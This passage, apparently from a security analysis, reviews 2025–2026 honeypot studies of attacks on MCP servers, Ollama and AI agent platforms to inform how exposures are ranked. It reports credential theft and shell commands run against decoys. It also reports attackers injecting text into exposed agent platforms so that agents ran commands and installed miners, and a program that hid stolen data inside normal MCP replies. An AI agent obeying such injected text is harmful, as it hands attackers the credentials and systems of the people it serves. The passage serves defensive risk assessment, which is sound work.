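Researchers can also put a decoy server, or honeypot, on the internet and record who attacks it. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up three kinds of MCP decoy. In an undated report from October 2025 or later, it said scanners found every decoy within days but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP. Techzine reports that in a study by another company, Pillar Security, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic by the end of January 2026. Pillar thinks the people behind these searches were preparing to move deeper into companies' networks.

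Decoys from the summer of 2026 show exploitation. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises a test of an MCP server with no login, though the summary comes from a shared threat feed and doesn't name the researchers. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) imitated 14 AI services, including MCP. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines.

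| Source | Period in 2026 | Traffic | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | May–July | About 1,000 sources, of which 596 used MCP | 24 sources exploited the server, running 628 shell commands |
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | May–July | 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses | 601 requests carried a program for stealing credentials, all from three addresses |
| Elzer and colleagues | June–September | 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses | Mostly searches for models, with some attempts to read files, mine cryptocurrency and use tools |

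These figures suggest that someone will attack A. Only about 2% of the sources in OffSeq's summary exploited the server, but one is enough. Forkast adds that the listed methods of NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), include running commands through MCP.

The decoy results also support giving keys a lot of weight. Of the 24 sources that exploited the MCP decoy, 19 looked for credentials and only four tried to escape the container. Attackers later used three of the stolen keys on a live AWS account. The SANS Internet Storm Center found scanners checking web servers for credential files for AI assistants and the main cloud providers.

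Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a program that would have returned what it stole inside an ordinary MCP reply, so a block on outgoing connections, like the one on A, would not have stopped it. A belongs in tier 3 because it holds no keys, so the team needs to check that nobody has left one there.

The evidence for B is weaker. Wiz saw attackers send text to exposed agent platforms, hoping an agent would run a command. Some succeeded and installed cryptocurrency miners. Sekoia recorded an attacker stealing credentials from a decoy agent platform and trying to misuse its agent. These attackers contacted the platforms directly, whereas B's attacker would have to wait for the agent to read a web page. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded no session in which an agent made a series of tool calls, but they warn that a capable attacker could have recognised their decoy and left.

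None of these decoys imitates an HR server inside an office, so they provide no evidence about E. If an office network has no reported attacks, that may be because nobody is attacking it or because nobody is monitoring it for attacks.

Raw event counts can also greatly overstate the likelihood of exploitation. In OffSeq's *Mirage field report*, which covers ordinary internet services, a set of decoys logged 5.4 million events labelled with a CVE in 27 days. About 99.9% of these were password guesses and port scans, and only 3,572 were actual exploits.

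Decoys can't show how much harm follows either, because they hold nothing real. In a real breach at the German web host Mittwald, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in the company's MCP server, read the session tokens of customers who used it and compromised 56 customer projects. The procedure's third step is meant to find this kind of spread, where a flaw in one server gives an attacker access to many customers' systems.

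None of these decoy studies compares ranking methods, so they can't show whether ranking by reach prevents more harm than ranking by CVSS. Muth and Margraf cite research in which combining CVSS, EPSS and KEV helped teams prioritise CVEs in both ordinary IT and industrial systems. For a comparable test of agent toolchains, researchers would rank the exposures at many companies by several methods, then record which exposures attackers used and how much harm each attack caused.
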